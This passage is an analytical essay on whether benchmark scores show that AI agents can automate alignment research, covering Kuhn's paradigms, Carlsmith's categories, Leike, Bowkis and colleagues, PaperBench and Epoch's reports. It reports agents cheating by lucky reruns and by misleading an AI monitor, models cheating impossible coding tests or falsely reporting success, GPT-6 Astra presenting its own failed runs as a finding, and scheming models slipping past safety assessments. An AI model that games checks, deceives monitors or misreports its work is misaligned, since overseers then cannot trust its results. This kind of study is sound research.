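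The safety argument is only partly convincing. One version of the August paper says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, while the other refers more cautiously to pre-specified benchmarks. The caution is justified because people selected the benchmarks, after reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each, and language models do some of the grading. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these they resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and in eight they tried to mislead the AI monitor about a plan that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the count includes only cheating that a second monitor found, and Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal such plans in their reasoning, as Opus 4.8 usually does.

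Both studies are strong evidence that agents can take over the search for training methods once someone has defined a failure and built good tests for it. In the earlier formula, they suggest that s is already high for this part of alignment research. They don't measure u, because people had done the unscorable work before the agents started. Someone had to notice that models flatter their users, decide that this mattered and work out how to measure it.

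Chen and colleagues accept that rare or newly discovered failures may have no benchmark, which would leave their agents with nothing to optimize. One remedy they propose is a tool that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into an evaluation. A person or a model would still have to recognize that the transcripts showed a failure. Some failures may also appear only after an AI system has worked for days, in which case a team could not test 150 fixes at half an hour each. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities in such cases, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

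## Do high scores say anything about alignment work without agreed questions or methods?

Chen and colleagues' agents could start work only because people had already named ten alignment failures and built tests for them. Much alignment research has to begin earlier, with questions that researchers don't yet agree how to ask. Anyone who takes high benchmark scores as a sign that models are ready for that work relies on three premises:

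1. The scores reflect real skill at research that a program can score.
2. This skill carries over to alignment questions that no program can score.
3. If it doesn't carry over, people will notice before they act on the results.

High scores reflect real skill, even after discounting them somewhat for poor code and lucky reruns. It is much less certain that this skill carries over to alignment work without agreed questions or methods, or that people would notice if it didn't.

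### What "pre-paradigmatic" means

The term goes back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, a paradigm in Kuhn's narrower sense is a piece of research that a whole field treats as a model, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. Scientists draw new puzzles and ways to solve them from the paradigm, and they judge solutions by its standard. Sharing a paradigm lets them do what Kuhn calls normal science, which resembles solving a crossword because the solver expects to find an answer and knows roughly what one looks like.

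An immature science has no such model. In this "pre-paradigm" period, rival schools follow different procedures and theories and spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. The period ends when one school solves shared problems so impressively that it wins over its rivals' followers.

Benchmark builders need an accepted standard for judging solutions, which is one of the things a paradigm supplies. They can use a field's accepted standard if it has one, as METR did with running time for RE-Bench, but otherwise they have to pick one school's standard or leave the question out.

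Several areas of alignment still lack agreed questions or methods. One is what distinguishes an agent with goals from a program whose behavior only looks purposeful. Another is what it means for a model to know something it doesn't report. Researchers would have to settle that before they could tell whether a method for eliciting latent knowledge had worked. A third concerns models that behave like villains. In a 2026 interview with the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, could not say what would distinguish a model that is "intrinsically evil" from one that is only playing a role.

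Researchers describe the state of the field differently. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* reports that people often call alignment pre-paradigmatic, especially agent foundations, the theory of what agents are, but that researchers broadly agree on which phenomena and problems need a paradigm. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, describes a field moving from open-ended questions toward concrete problems, such as how to build safety standards that people can audit.

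Some parts of alignment research have come closer than others to agreed questions and methods. Work on weak-to-strong supervision now has a standard puzzle, a set of methods and a score, so it looks a lot like normal science. But a high score will impress only researchers who already accept a small model's mistakes as a fair stand-in for human ones. The researchers who judged TASTE's proposals initially agreed little with one another, roughly as one would expect in a field without a shared standard, though careless reading also contributed.

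### Three ways to judge a piece of research

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can judge the result.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Check whether a measured quantity improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Compare it with experiments, predictions or mathematics | Finding that a model trained on insecure code also misbehaves elsewhere |
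| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Criticizing a safety plan that nobody can test yet |

In this scheme, "conceptual" describes how people judge a result, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because mathematics and observation could test it. A question can also change category, as ideas about deceptive models did when models became capable enough for experiments on what had mostly been a matter of argument.

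RE-Bench, InnovationEval and TasteVal all measure whether a number goes up. Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations are closer to normal science, and the agents did badly on them. Very few tests cover conceptual research.

Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research because people have a poor record of judging it. Disagreements in philosophy, politics and predictions about the future tend to persist, whereas physicists and biologists have often reached a consensus. But the work itself may be no harder for models. By spring 2025, Carlsmith already considered them better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments to finish. A low score on an engineering benchmark is therefore weak evidence about conceptual research too, since a model could be bad at writing GPU code and still be good at finding flaws in a safety plan.

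How much conceptual work developers need depends on what they are trying to build. Carlsmith expects a safe superintelligence to require a lot of it. An AI system that does alignment research as well as the top human experts might not, just as people could build an AI physicist without first doing much physics themselves. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that a lot of ordinary empirical work would be enough for that more modest goal, although someone would still have to combine the results into a judgment about risk.

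Automating the empirical part first would also help with the rest, because automated researchers could test methods for judging work that people can't judge unaided. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can reproduce them with the model's help. They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether a debate between two models helps readers find the mistakes they had missed. They could also train a model on easy problems, measure its performance on harder ones that people can still check, and use the trend to estimate its performance on problems that nobody can check.

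This is a sensible order of work, since it starts with what agents already do fairly well, but the last step is still an extrapolation. Carlsmith concedes that such experiments are harder to run in the fields that most resemble conceptual alignment research, where correct answers are harder to get. Someone also has to make a conceptual judgment about whether a physicist puzzling over string theory is a fair model of an alignment researcher checking a more capable AI system.

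### Leike's case for the measurable part

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks developers may be able to automate alignment research without first solving the hardest part. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that the company made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success, even though its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. Leike's best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks the team had labels for, so its techniques had nothing to improve. If that is right, the techniques might still work on other fuzzy tasks.

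Leike argues that much alignment work has become measurable anyway. Researchers can score weak-to-strong supervision by the performance gap recovered, and finished models by having one AI system audit another. For other work, they could write a rubric, let agents optimize against it and revise it whenever the agents exploit a loophole. Judgment calls take up a very small fraction of the time that Leike's colleagues spend on research. Leike's post and Anthropic's account of its automated researchers both suggest that trying many ideas could partly make up for poor judgment.

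The time argument is a good argument about speed. If judgment takes 5% of a researcher's time and agents do everything else instantly, research could run up to 20 times as fast, even if the agents have no judgment. At that speed, though, the researcher would be making 20 times as many judgment calls and doing nothing else.

Jacob Pfau, then at the UK AI Security Institute, argued in a reply to Leike's post that nobody can separate out the 5%, because an agent makes small judgment calls throughout its work, such as what to plot or which pattern to mention. The personas agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study made such a call when it decided to measure traits by counting words, which undermined the experiment. Pfau adds that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the work, they may all make the same mistake, with no independent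 group to notice it.

Leike's plan also requires that people can read and understand what the automated researcher does. Leike expects this to hold for a system at about human level, but says that aligning more capable systems is an unsolved problem. Leike compares it to optimizing for an evaluation that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust.

### Whether skill carries over

A more optimistic view is that models will become good at uncheckable work as a side effect of training on checkable work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, cites a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the idea that training on an ever wider range of mostly verifiable tasks will have this effect. There is some support for this view in the fact that models write well, even though no program can score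 good writing.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is the wrong example because people recognize good writing fairly reliably. Developers could therefore have trained models to write well using human feedback, and the skill need not have come from training on mathematics or code. Human feedback fails on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgment is systematically flawed.

Irving, a co-author of the paper, still expects models' fuzzier skills to lag behind their checkable ones, but not by years. In the interview, Irving said this doesn't require much generalization. Companies learn from how customers use their models, buy or generate data for the weak spots, and have models criticize their own answers. Each round extends training a little further from what a program can check. This is plausible for much office work, where customers eventually find out that a plan failed. It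 is less convincing for a theory of agency, because no customer will report that the theory is wrong.

A model's skill can also carry over to a new task without the intended behavior. A Google DeepMind team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist statements, then taught it to write poetry. It readily wrote racist poems. Sparrow dates from around 2022, and better models may generalize better. Still, an automated alignment researcher has to try to find the right answer, not just a convincing one, and a high score on tasks that a program can check is little evidence of what it will do on tasks that a program can't.

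Carlsmith notes that skill at number-go-up tasks might transfer to such alignment work only in much more powerful models, which are more likely to scheme. Developers would then have less reason to trust a model by the time it could do this work well.

There is little direct evidence that high scores carry over to alignment work without agreed questions or methods. METR found models worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, and the large gains on TasteVal came with no visible gain on TASTE. In June, Irving regretted the lack of a public chart of progress on tasks that programs can't verify, because many people believe such progress has stalled and a chart could test that belief.

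### Theorems, and what to prove

The strongest evidence for optimism comes from mathematics. In 2026 AI disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. AI has since proved other major open results, and a computer has checked some of those proofs step by step. These successes show that models are good at more than engineering.

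High scores matter for alignment because some of its questions can become theorems. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving cofounded in 2026, wants to prove asymptotic guarantees that, under certain assumptions about training, the chance of unsafe behavior becomes tolerably low as training time and data increase. Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Irving argues that theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a proof provides a purely verifiable reward. Even a very abstract question of this kind can be scored once someone has stated it precisely.

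One proposal for supervising very capable models is to have two of them debate while a person judges. Beth Barnes, now at METR, tested the idea at OpenAI with human debaters arguing about physics problems. Barnes found and fixed several flaws in the rules, but got stuck on one that let a dishonest debater win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the error in it. The honest debater might sense that something was wrong, but couldn't say where the mistake was when the other debater demanded to know.

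A computer could verify a proof that honesty wins whenever the debaters can find every flaw, but the theorem wouldn't apply to debaters like these, who can't. Researchers had no reason to look for a theorem with weaker assumptions until Barnes discovered this gap by watching people argue.

Mathematicians have long agreed on what a famous conjecture states and why it matters. No such agreement exists for honesty or agency, and a proof checker will pass a valid theorem about a useless definition. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and it said in June that models were worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems to choose. It plans to test its theories with experiments, because even a formal proof about a simplified model would leave doubts about the real system.

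### Rewarding insights that people can check

Developers might not need transfer if they could reward conceptual progress directly. People can often check an idea they would never have had themselves. For example, if a model claims that an experiment measures something other than what its designers intended, they can test the claim with another experiment. A developer could then reward the model if the claim held up.

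Some readers of Carlsmith's essay doubt that rewarding a model for finding flaws in safety arguments would produce a good researcher. People can check whether a flaw the model points out is real, but they can't check its report that there are none. A model that names four real flaws would earn the same reward whether the argument has four flaws or twenty. The reward also favors flaws that are quick to confirm. By Wei's criteria, the task is poorly suited to training anyway, because one check could take an expert days and the next expert might disagree.

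Planting mistakes in an otherwise sound argument solves part of the problem, because the trainer then knows how many there are to find. But someone has to know how to make a mistake in order to plant it, and the flaws that matter most in a new field may be ones nobody has thought of.

Capabilities research has a similar gap, because nobody can verify that a model has suggested the best training method it could have found. But missing a better method only wastes some computing power, which is less serious than missing a flaw in a safety argument, since that could lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

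### When nobody notices the error

Bowkis and colleagues address the last premise, that people would notice bad work in time. They consider a plan in which each model helps researchers align its successor, and people hand over more of the research each time. They assume that the first model isn't scheming, meaning that it doesn't strategically pursue a hidden objective. Even then, they argue, the plan could leave everyone convinced that a dangerous model was safe.

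Each round of the plan has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. The assessment could be a formal report or one expert's judgment. To justify releasing the model, it has to show a low risk and be calibrated. If developers put the risk at 1% for each of a hundred models, about one of them should turn out to be scheming.

Nobody can measure this number directly, because giving a possibly scheming system real power and waiting to see what happens would be too dangerous. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, readings from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. People find some fuzzy judgments easy, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, but judging what a body of research implies is much harder. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example,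 widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether", and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905.

Researchers also have to combine their evidence, and they can get this wrong even if every study is correct. Suppose an assessor initially estimates a 50% probability that a new model is scheming. Ten studies each use a test that a harmless model always passes and a scheming one passes half the time, and the new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten only once in 1,024 attempts, so the estimated probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

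Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong, in which case a schemer would pass every test. The correct estimate is then about 9%, roughly 90 times as high. Ten more studies based on the same theory would leave it at 9%. An automated research program could produce them with very little effort, which would make the case look stronger without reducing the risk.

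Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why the mistakes may be harder to find when AI systems do the research:

- Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- Models make mistakes that people wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal its purpose to the model taking the test.
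- Solutions for very capable systems may depend on arguments that people can't follow.
- Copies of a model share their weights and training data, so their errors are more likely to coincide than those of different people.

The paper's introduction also gives the volume of research as a reason, because more studies mean more hidden connections between them, and reviewers may have to rush.

The paper's evidence from current models supports only part of this argument. When researchers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Evaluators could count these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. Nobody can count undetected errors, so the prediction that AI research will contain more of them rests on reasoning about how developers train models. In Kirgis and colleagues'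 study, the TabPFN agent's own AI referee spotted the flaw in the agent's main argument, so an agent and its reviewer don't always share a blind spot.

In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* why this may not hold for alignment. The most direct test of a drug is to give it to a patient, but that can kill, while a petri dish test is safe but may be misleading. Capabilities researchers can get feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct, because a good idea eventually improves benchmark results or profits. Alignment researchers can't release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and try again. Griffin leaves open whether they can find safer tests that are still direct enough, and thinks the answer is key to whether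 automated alignment research can keep up.

### Overstated, or impossible to tell

One claim is that benchmark scores overstate how good models are at conceptual alignment work, meaning that u is well below s in the earlier formula. Another is that nobody can tell whether they do, because people can't measure u. It is awkward to hold both claims about the same task, because if nobody can measure u, nobody knows that it is well below s.

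The evidence that high scores overstate models' ability comes from work that experts can judge at least roughly, such as rating arguments, choosing between proposals and grading a paper on a question they have studied themselves. Models with excellent engineering scores did poorly on all of these tasks. The samples are small, but the results are consistent.

The claim that nobody could tell whether an answer is right is too strong for much of this work. Bowkis and colleagues themselves suggest two kinds of task with known answers. The first kind is easy for an expert to judge but hard for a novice, so researchers can test which methods help the novice. The second comes from research completed after a model's training data ends. The claim is most convincing for the overall safety assessment of a system more capable than anyone checking it, because nobody would know the answer before the system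 was released.

For such an assessment, developers need to know how often their reviewers catch a serious flaw. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the assessment contains one, and reviewers always approve sound work. If they catch 90% of serious flaws, their approval lowers the chance to about 4%. If they catch only 10%, it lowers the chance to only about 28%, although the approval looks the same. A benchmark score can't provide this catch rate, because it measures the model's work. Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable agents to produce more complex work that is harder to evaluate, so the catch rate could fall as scores rise.

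## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to choose tasks more broadly

The table compares the main cases by who set the question, who defined success, what graded the work, and how AI did against people.

| Case | Who set the question | Who defined success | Scorer | AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | METR | METR | Program | Behind at eight hours in 2024; Claude Opus 4.6 later passed 97% of runs |
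| SWE-bench code review | Software projects | Test writers, then maintainers | Tests, then maintainers | Maintainers would reject about half of the AI code that passed the tests |
| Tasks delegated at OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI's researchers | AI agent | 46% success on two-to-four-hour tasks, no human comparison |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Contest organizers | Contest organizers | Program | Small gains at about human cost, no major invention |
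| InnovationEval | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Program, with people reading the write-ups | At most 15% of a human method's gain |
| TasteVal | Jaffe and Sherburn | Jaffe and Sherburn | Program | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Anthropic's researchers | Anthropic's researchers | Program | Recovered 0.97 of the gap, against 0.23 |
| Ten alignment failures | Anthropic's researchers | Builders of public benchmarks | Program, partly using language models | Ahead on all seven failures with human proposals |
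| Designing evaluations | METR, in outline | METR's researchers | METR's researchers | Borderline |
| Shadow evaluations | Authors of unpublished papers | The same authors | The same authors | Both papers well short of acceptance |
| TASTE | Safety researchers and a language model | Safety researchers | Program that compares choices with theirs | 41% to 60%, against 77% |

The type of scorer is a poor guide to how well AI does. A program graded both TASTE and InnovationEval, and models did badly on both. The way people defined success is a better guide. In the last three rows, success was mainly a matter of expert opinion, which the agent had to guess. In most of the rows where AI matched or beat people, someone had chosen a measure of success before the work began, and the agent could check its progress any number of times.

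InnovationEval doesn't fit this pattern, since its agents had a score to work with. But the human comparison can matter as much as the task. Epoch AI compared InnovationEval's agents with a successful published invention, while Jaffe and Sherburn compared theirs with individual experts who had 40 GPU hours.

The last three rows also have the least evidence, with two graded papers, 92 pairs of proposals and an unknown number of evaluation designs. The best-controlled test of the pattern is the version of TasteVal with a hidden score. Hiding the score roughly halved one model's efficiency, but the test covered only four tasks.

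People chose the question or subject in every row, so the table can't show how well AI would do if it chose for itself. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) offers a hint. It compared models with the published work of one leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Sampling from a list of what researchers do

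Most benchmark builders started with work they could score. They could instead list what researchers do (a sampling frame, in statistics) and draw tasks from that list. The main benefit is that if a builder can't make a task for 15 of the 60 activities on a list, readers can see which 15 are missing.

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, made an early list of AI research tasks for Epoch AI by interviewing eight AI researchers and engineers. Their work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Owen judged coding, debugging and monitoring training runs easier to automate than high-level planning or interpreting results, but was less sure about performance engineering, which means making a system use less computing or memory. OpenAI's figures from two years later fit this fairly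 well, since its agents did much better at checking training runs than at complex inference coding.

A builder who works from a list of research activities still has to turn each one into a task, and could cover the whole list while including only the part of each activity that a program can score. For example, Owen's category of analyzing results includes deciding whether an experiment confirms a hypothesis and working out why a system behaves as it does, but the evaluation suggested for it was to find scaling laws from existing experimental data, which a program can score.

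Two of the eight interview participants stressed the work of organizing training across many machines, which is vital at companies with large computing budgets, but nobody suggested a concrete way to test it. Published research and existing benchmarks also contain little about it.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) has since proposed a much finer list, with more than sixty tasks in six categories, apparently the same categories that OpenAI later used to sort its agents' work. The title refers to O\*NET, a database that economists use to look up the tasks in about 1,000 US occupations. O\*NET's closest match to an AI researcher begins with "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI company does. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. It rated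 each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the work with little or no human involvement.

The authors compiled the list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and they call the ratings quite subjective. They also warn that AI systems might one day do research in ways that hardly resemble human work. For example, agents with other ways to share information might not need to write memos.

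Anyone who samples from such a list must also decide how much each task counts. Suppose 20 of 60 tasks involve writing code and three involve choosing what to study. A random sample would contain almost seven times as many coding tasks as choosing tasks, and splitting the coding tasks more finely would increase the imbalance without any change in the research. Weighting by hours wouldn't help much, because high-level planning takes relatively little time even though Owen found it crucial to a project's productivity. No choice of weights is neutral, so a builder should publish a score for each category and let readers apply their own weights.

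In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues object to sampling frames of this kind for the economy as a whole. They argue that a benchmark for frontier models should cover the fields where those models will matter most, not fields picked by share of GDP or from O\*NET. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including alignment. This is a reasonable way to choose fields, but it doesn't determine which parts of alignment research to include. If the tasks were spread evenly, alignment would have about 19, and all of them could be problems with a numerical score.

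### Breaking a project into hundreds of small requirements

A large piece of research may have no single score but contain many parts that someone can check. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers that a leading machine-learning conference selected for special presentation in 2024. The agent reads a paper and writes all the code needed to reproduce its results, without using the original code. A fresh computer then runs the agent's script, which helps graders tell real results from numbers that the agent typed in.

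A rubric divides each replication into pass-or-fail requirements. The 20 papers have 8,316 requirements in total, each small enough for an expert who knows the paper to check in under 15 minutes. The score is a weighted average. An agent gets some credit for correct code that it never runs, and more if the experiment runs but gives the wrong result.

Each of these detailed rubrics took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. Grading a submission by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, to do it for about $66 per submission.

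Starace and colleagues then compared the model's grades with those of human experts. The model had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of the model's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found. They consider the model a reasonable stand-in for a human judge.

The remaining errors don't all cancel out, even over hundreds of requirements. Suppose a judge is right 84% of the time, whether or not the work meets a requirement. If a submission really meets a share t of its requirements, the judge will on average pass

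0.84t + 0.16(1 − t) = 0.16 + 0.68t.

A submission that meets 20% of the requirements would then score about 30%, and one that meets 90% would score about 77%. This judge overrates weak work and underrates strong work, so a real improvement of 10 points appears as about 7. Evaluators can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates, but they would need to remeasure them for each new generation of agents, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

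Starace and colleagues also offer a version in which the judge reads the code but nobody runs it. This cuts grading costs by about 85%. For o1, however, scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so results on the cheaper version only roughly predict results on the full one.

Thousands of requirements can make a benchmark look larger than it is, because an agent that misunderstands one paper may fail hundreds of them at once. For judging how an agent would do on other papers, the effective sample size is closer to 20, the number of papers, than to 8,316, the number of requirements.

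PaperBench covers more of the research process than RE-Bench because agents have to understand an argument, build all the experiments and get them to run. But the original authors had already chosen the question and found the answer, which made it possible to write such a detailed rubric. MLR-Bench, another benchmark from 2025, is meant to avoid this limitation. It uses 201 open-ended tasks from machine-learning conference workshops, and a language model judges the work against general review criteria. These criteria don't require a known answer, but they give the judge less to check. One of the AI review tools in Kirgis and colleagues' study recommended accepting early drafts of papers that experts later rejected.

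### Grading an organization's own work

An organization that knows what it expects of its staff can apply the same standard to AI. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried this with three tasks from Ho's own job. *How close is AI to taking my job* counted a task as complete only if Ho would want to use the result, and the models failed all three.

Epoch AI then extended the idea to more of its staff's work in the Epoch Automation Reports. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

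*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that graders judged the models' work by the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over a task.

A score of 65% may overstate the models' research ability, because they may have met the easier criteria. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. It might still get credit under a rubric for designing the experiment, running it and analyzing the results, even though its main conclusion was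 wrong.

A model can have a very high average score and still produce a lot of unusable work. If a task has 20 criteria and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Benchmark builders should therefore report both the average and the share of results that people would accept unchanged. They could also make some criteria mandatory, as FrontierCode does.

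The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work such as designing informative experiments. This agrees with the pattern in the comparison table, and here a single organization, the graders' own, set the standard for both kinds of work. The pattern also persisted in the next models. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

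Eleven tasks from one small research organization can't represent AI research in general, and the set includes graphic design, which is hardly part of AI research. The set also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult, but it also lowers the average score below what it would be across all of the organization's work. A builder could avoid this by continuing to report solved tasks in a separate category.

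### Measuring automation where research happens

All of these methods require someone to choose tasks. Chan and colleagues also propose observing the research itself. Nine of their 14 metrics come from staff surveys, company records or monitoring of real work. The table describes five of them.

| Metric | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to directing and reviewing AI | Hours don't measure quality, and tracking them raises privacy concerns |
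| AI's role in major decisions | Whether AI proposes priorities or recommends training runs | Staff have to judge how much AI's contribution mattered |
| Defects in AI-produced work | How many errors get past human review | People disagree about what counts as a defect in research |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams | Estimates can be wrong, and people's expectations change |
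| Number of researchers | Whether fewer people can do the same research | Companies may hire more people while AI makes each one more productive |

If an AI company started letting models choose its research questions, the second metric could detect the change even though no program can score the questions. But it would measure only how much the company relied on AI, not how well the AI chose. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together. They would be concerned if AI played a larger part in high-stakes decisions while the number of defects in its work rose.

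The defect metric comes closest to measuring quality. Companies would randomly sample code changes, data analyses and training run logs, and record any fault, its severity, when someone found it and what kind of review the work had received. This is fairly simple for code, but people may find faults in a scientific paper only years later. Reviewers may also be better at catching human errors than AI ones.

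Access is also an obstacle because the companies hold nearly all of this information, and much of it could reveal their strategy. Outsiders can estimate researcher numbers and computing use from public sources. For more sensitive metrics, such as AI's role in major decisions, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals.

### The price of breadth

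Covering more kinds of research usually means using expert graders, and their time limits the number of tasks. Suppose experts grade an agent's work on ten tasks and accept four results. The agent's success rate is 40%, but ten tasks say little about its success on similar work. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty for small samples. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96, the 95% interval is

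[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For four successes in ten tasks, the interval runs from about 17% to 69%. The table shows how it narrows with more tasks and how much expert time grading would take at 10 hours per result.

| Tasks | Successes | 95% interval | Grading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 17% to 69% | 100 hours |
| 40 | 16 | 26% to 55% | 400 hours |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% | 1,000 hours |
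| 400 | 160 | 35% to 45% | 4,000 hours |

Suppose a new model succeeds at eight of ten tasks instead of four. If the two models were equally good and attempted separate random samples of tasks, a difference at least this large would occur about 17% of the time. Evaluators would need about 390 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in success rate from 40% to 50%. At 10 hours per result, grading one model would take an expert about two working years. Small sets of expert-graded tasks therefore can't track the modest gains between releases.

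Benchmarks graded by people can reveal larger changes. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare AI work on freelance projects with a paid professional's version. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of projects on which AI did at least as well rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. With 240 projects, the 95% intervals are about 1% to 5% and 12% to 21%, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

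Evaluators can learn more from a small set of tasks by giving every model the same ones, so that no model gets an easier sample. Grading on a scale also gives more information than pass or fail. Running each model many times on the same ten tasks helps less, because it measures performance on those tasks more precisely but doesn't show how the model would do on others.

These intervals also depend on the graders being right and the tasks being a random sample of the work people care about. Few benchmarks meet either condition, so the true uncertainty is usually greater.

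### What to report with a score

Readers need to know which kinds of work a benchmark's builders left out, and why. Garikaparthi and colleagues usefully describe how they reduced 1,387 papers to five. Builders could go further and separate the papers they dropped for lack of a score from those that needed too much computing. With a list of research activities, they could also name the ones their tasks don't cover. This would show what the score excludes and give a rough idea of 1 − p in the earlier formula for overstatement, though it wouldn't show how well a model does the missing work.

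Benchmark builders should also report scores separately for each type of scorer, because an average over work graded by programs, language models and people mostly reflects how many tasks of each type they happened to include.

When people or language models grade the work, benchmark builders should report how often two graders agree, including on cases the builders later removed. Readers can better interpret TASTE's 77% agreement if they also know that researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals.

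Finally, people should check a random sample of the automatically scored work, including some that the program failed. The sample can correct the overall score, but its value depends on how often the program and the people agree. Suppose a program passes 60% of 400 results and experts regrade 40 of them. Among the 40, they reject eight that the program passed and accept two that it failed. Their pass rate on this sample is 15 points lower than the program's, so the corrected overall score is 45%. The margin of error is about 15 points either way, hardly better than it would be using the experts' 40 grades alone.

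If the experts instead rejected three of the program's passes and accepted one of its failures, the corrected score would be 55%, with a margin of about 10 points. Without the program, they would have to grade about 88 results to get the same precision. Scoring by program saves expert time only after experts have shown that it's accurate.

### A set of alignment tasks

Chan and colleagues name tests of safety research as one of the main gaps in current evaluations. In a hypothetical example with invented results, a nonprofit builds a set of 60 alignment tasks and groups them by Carlsmith's three ways of judging research.

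| Kind of work | Scorer | Tasks | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a measured quantity, such as how often a model flatters users | Program | 30 | 27 (90%) | 74% to 97% |
| Explaining a model's behavior through experiments | Experts who have studied the same question | 20 | 8 (40%) | 22% to 61% |
| Finding flaws in safety arguments | Experts, with some flaws planted in advance | 10 | 2 (20%) | 6% to 51% |

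The average is 62%. If the nonprofit had made 10 tasks of the first kind and 30 of the last, the average would have been 38% with the same success rates. If the results were reported separately, readers could see that the model was much better at improving a measurement than at the other two kinds of work, but the samples are too small to tell which of those two it was worse at.

People would also check some of the results that the program scored. They might find that a model flatters users less because it has become rude, or that it now refuses harmless requests. For the experiments, graders should judge human work alongside the AI's without knowing which is which. The shadow evaluations lacked this comparison.

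The safety arguments need different treatment because experts will often disagree about whether an objection succeeds. The nonprofit should keep those cases and publish the disagreement, since leaving them out would make the field look more settled than it is. The planted flaws would also show how many serious mistakes the human reviewers miss.

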